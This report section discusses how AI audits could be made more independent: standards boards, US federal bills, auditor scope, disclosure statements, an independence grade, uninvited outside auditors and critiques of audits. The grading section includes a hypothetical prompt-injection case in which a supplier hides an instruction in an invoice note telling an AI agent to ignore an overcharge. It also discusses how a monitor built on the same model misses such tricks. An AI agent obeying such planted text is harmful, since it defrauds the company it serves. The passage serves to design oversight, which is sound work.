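*The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* (Manheim, Martin and colleagues, 2024) proposes a permanent board to write and update criteria for AI audits. It argues that fixed standards are harmful as well as insufficient, because inconsistent documents multiply, go out of date and get ignored. In less than a year, for example, ChatGPT changed underlying models, then gained the ability to interpret and create images. An audit standard written for the original version would have missed much of what the product could do by the end of that year.

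A model can also become more dangerous without changing. One that writes computer code may be of no use to a bioterrorist until someone releases better software for designing organisms. In early 2023, programmers built AutoGPT, which combined several copies of an existing language model to carry out multi-step plans. OpenAI had not anticipated this when it evaluated the model. Unlike a committee that disbands after publishing a standard, a standing board could add a test when something like this happened.

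Manheim and colleagues also propose that auditors examine how a company develops its models and whether its staff take safety seriously, instead of testing only the finished product. They want people whom AI may harm to help decide what auditors look at. They cite the pharmaceutical industry as a warning that companies can capture the bodies that write their standards.

A board that can tighten a standard quickly can also relax it quickly, as the PCAOB's recent delay of a new rule for audit firms shows. Companies would also have to keep up with changing requirements, which is harder for small ones. Even with excellent criteria, a company could still limit the audit to its least important product unless the board could decide who needs an audit and what it covers.

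### Who would decide under the federal bills?

A government could instead write the criteria itself or reject a company's. In a September 2026 letter, a coalition that included Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund asked the US Senate to have the government, "not AI companies", set binding safety standards. The coalition also asked for mandatory independent audits and for Congress to leave stronger state laws in place (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026).

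Congress had not passed any such law by early December. *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), from the news publication Transformer, compares three major proposals. All of them would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, but they differ in how much they would leave to developers:

- **The FRONTIER Act**, in its revised form, sets no binding federal safety standards. Developers or an industry body could therefore still end up writing many of the criteria.
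- **The MONITOR Act** would require approval before a developer released an advanced model. A developer could still propose its own threshold, but the regulator would not have to accept it.
- **The SAFE AI Act**, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. They could see the evidence for themselves instead of relying on what the developer chose to report. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

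A regulator with a veto would take more control away from developers than any private board could, but it would need staff who can judge frontier models and would delay even safe ones. The Federation of American Scientists says recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence of federal agencies, so it prefers accredited private auditors under government supervision. That would give politicians less control over individual audits, but somebody would still have to set the standards the auditors use.

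### Letting the auditor widen the scope

An evaluator whose contract covers only cyberattacks may notice that a model gives surprisingly good advice on growing dangerous viruses, but have no right to investigate further or to mention it in the report.

Brundage and colleagues would let auditors choose their own metrics and criteria and adjust the scope as problems emerge. Auditors would check the company's claims and compare its conduct with the law and with good practice elsewhere in the industry. They would examine the whole organisation, including models it uses only internally. The company could correct factual errors in a draft but not influence the conclusions. Standard contract terms would make it harder to shop around for a more lenient auditor.

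They also propose four AI Assurance Levels to show readers how much confidence an audit deserves. They recommend level 1, the best that auditors achieve now, as a minimum for frontier AI. At level 2, which they want the leading developers to reach soon, auditors see more private information, rely less on the company's statements and assess its risks more broadly. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. At level 4, auditors could rule out any significant deception by the company.

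The levels mostly measure how hard it would be for the company to mislead the auditor, and they don't settle how much danger is too much. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to have a say in the criteria, which carries the same risk of inconsistent verdicts as in the platform audits. Raji and colleagues warn against vague mandates for a related reason. An auditor who asks "Is there bias?" could look almost anywhere, but one who asks whether an advertising platform violates a particular section of the Fair Housing Act has a clear question that the company did not write. A sensible compromise would be to fix a minimum list of questions in advance and let the auditor add to it.

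Brundage and colleagues want a non-profit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the PCAOB, to keep auditors honest. The government would have the final say over its standards, and it could revoke an auditor's accreditation. This would help with careless or corrupt auditors, but it would help less with an honest auditor whose contract is too narrow, unless the body also set minimum terms for contracts.

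The main drawback is that a developer would have to show outsiders its training methods, security arrangements and perhaps the model's internal workings, and a leak could help competitors or attackers. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only a few auditors on the developer's premises, which is safer but leaves fewer people able to spot a mistake.

### Telling readers what the audit left out

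The Center for Democracy & Technology has suggested a much cheaper improvement. CDT (2025) recommends that auditors disclose their methods, the assumptions that shaped their work and which version of the system they examined. A certificate for the chatbot company might then carry a statement like this on its first page:

> This audit covered version 3 of the internal search tool but not the customer complaints chatbot. The company wrote the criteria for acceptable risk.

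An auditor could write those three sentences in a few minutes, and a customer could understand them without logging in to anything. They would not change the audit's scope, and they would help business customers more than people who have to use the chatbot anyway. The statement would work best if a regulator or standards body set its headings, since a company that chose its own would be tempted to leave out the awkward ones.

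*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) applies this idea to the individual records an audit relies on. Each important record would state whether the auditor's tool finished reading the source, which population the record came from, and what the auditor excluded and why. In the paper's example, a company monitored 3,413 web addresses and had to exclude 82 because its tool might have read only part of them. For 74 of these, the tool had stopped exactly at its size limit. A digital signature could prove that nobody had altered such a record, but the record would still cover only the beginning of the file.

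### Grading an audit by its weakest part

Ghanem and Al-Bander also want audit reports to grade independence instead of simply claiming it. They designed the grade for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, and for auditors who use AI agents themselves. An audit gets a score from 0 to 3 on each of three questions:

- **Who controls the auditor?** A system that reviews itself scores 0, an outside firm that the company pays scores 2, and an auditor whom a third party appoints and pays scores 3.
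- **How much technology do the auditor and the audited system share?** An AI auditor built on the same model scores 0, because it is likely to have the same blind spots.
- **Who could have tampered with the evidence?** The system's own account of what it did scores 0. Records that even the company running the system could not have faked score 3.

The overall grade is the lowest of the three scores, since somebody who wants an undeserved pass needs to exploit only one weakness.

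Suppose a company uses an AI agent to check suppliers' invoices. A dishonest supplier hides an instruction in a note telling the agent to ignore an overcharge, and this works 100 times out of 1,000. The company's internal audit team then checks the invoices with a second agent built on the same model. Ghanem and Al-Bander assume that 90% of the first agent's misses come from weaknesses the second agent shares, so the second agent catches only about ten of the 100. They also assume that an internal team reports 60% of what it finds, so about six of the 100 overcharges reach the report.

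| Who checks the agent | Control | Technology | Evidence | Grade | Share of missed overcharges reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent itself | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Internal team, same model | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 5.9% |
| Outside firm, same model | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 8.9% |
| Outside firm, different technology | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 77.3% |
| Auditor appointed by a regulator, different technology | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 85.9% |

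In this example, changing the technology and protecting the records helps far more than hiring an outside firm that uses the same model, which makes little difference. Adding more auditors with the same model would barely help either, because most tricks that fool one would fool the others.

The percentages follow from Ghanem and Al-Bander's assumptions and do not measure any real audit. The grade also depends on how they divided each scale, so splitting one level into two could change an audit's grade even if the audit stayed the same. The top score for evidence requires special hardware or cryptography, which few companies could justify for a simple chatbot.

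More importantly, the grade does not measure whether the audit's criteria are good. An audit of the chatbot against the company's own 24-hour rule could get the highest grade if a regulator appointed the auditor and the auditor used different technology and tamper-proof records. Ghanem and Al-Bander acknowledge that a high grade on a badly designed audit amounts to "well-attested irrelevance".

### Auditors whom nobody invited

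Outsiders who work without the company's permission can choose their own scope and criteria. Raji and colleagues describe what this achieved in face recognition. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which did not work for the companies, had tested these systems regularly for years without measuring whether they worked equally well for different groups of people. After an outside audit called Gender Shades drew attention to the problem, the institute measured it and found that some systems were up to 100 times more likely to misidentify Asian and African American people than white men.

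Companies can make it risky to investigate them. Facebook sent a cease-and-desist letter to New York University researchers who were studying its advertising, and Instagram threatened the German group AlgorithmWatch with legal action. Clearview AI, which sells face recognition, subpoenaed civil society groups that had investigated it. Brundage and colleagues propose legal protection for researchers who act in good faith and follow established practices. Europe's Digital Services Act goes further by giving some researchers a right to data, but Raji and colleagues criticised the proposed version for limiting that right to academics.

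Outside auditors also need to know which products to examine. Raji and colleagues suggest a national system for reporting harm from algorithms, much as doctors and patients report the side effects of drugs. Auditors could then concentrate on products with many complaints, including products whose owners had decided that no audit law applied. But people in poorer and minority neighbourhoods complain less about some kinds of problem, so a system that relied only on complaints would overlook harm to them. Companies would also have to disclose where they use algorithms.

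Wider access to platform data can expose users' private information, and a developer can't safely give a copy of its most dangerous model to everyone who asks. Outsiders can also be wrong or have interests of their own, so they are better suited to finding problems that official audits have missed than to certifying that a company has none.

### Should firm rules replace audits?

Some critics think repairing audits is the wrong goal. The AI Now Institute, a research group that campaigns against concentrated power in the technology industry, argued in *Algorithmic Accountability: Moving Beyond Audits* (2023) that audits could strengthen large companies and distract from more fundamental measures. On this view, a legislator who votes for an audit can claim to have addressed a technology without deciding whether to limit or ban it.

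Raji and colleagues conclude that audits alone are unlikely to hold companies to account. They think an audit may be no better than a self-assessment if the company chooses and pays the auditor, controls the scope and access, and faces few consequences. They also quote a more optimistic view from the AI investor Kai-Fu Lee, who suggested in 2021 that outside watchdogs and concerned shareholders might work "even better than regulations".

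CDT's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) supports outside assessment in principle but warns that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than the public. It cites New York's hiring law, whose audit requirement was apparently too narrow to change what employers did. CDT's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) adds that even independent assessors struggle to design tests that measure what they intend, and that experts disagree about which risks matter most. Better rules on fees and contracts would not solve either problem.

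The Gujarat experiment is the best reply to AI Now. The state had firm pollution limits, backed by the threat of closure, and many plants exceeded them because auditors hid the violations. When the auditors became more honest, the plants polluted less. So even a firm rule needs someone to check whether companies obey it, though some rules need less checking than others. An inspector can tell fairly easily whether a shop is using a banned face recognition camera, but not whether the shop has "appropriately managed" the risks of a legal one.

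Another part of the same experiment supports AI Now's side. Duflo and colleagues sent retired Board staff to inspect a random half of the plants more often, which raised the average from 1.4 visits a year to 3.1. The Board cited these plants for more than twice as many violations, but did not impose significantly more of its costly penalties. In the preliminary analysis, pollution did not fall significantly. More frequent inspections appear to have achieved little because plants that failed them were unlikely to face a costly penalty.
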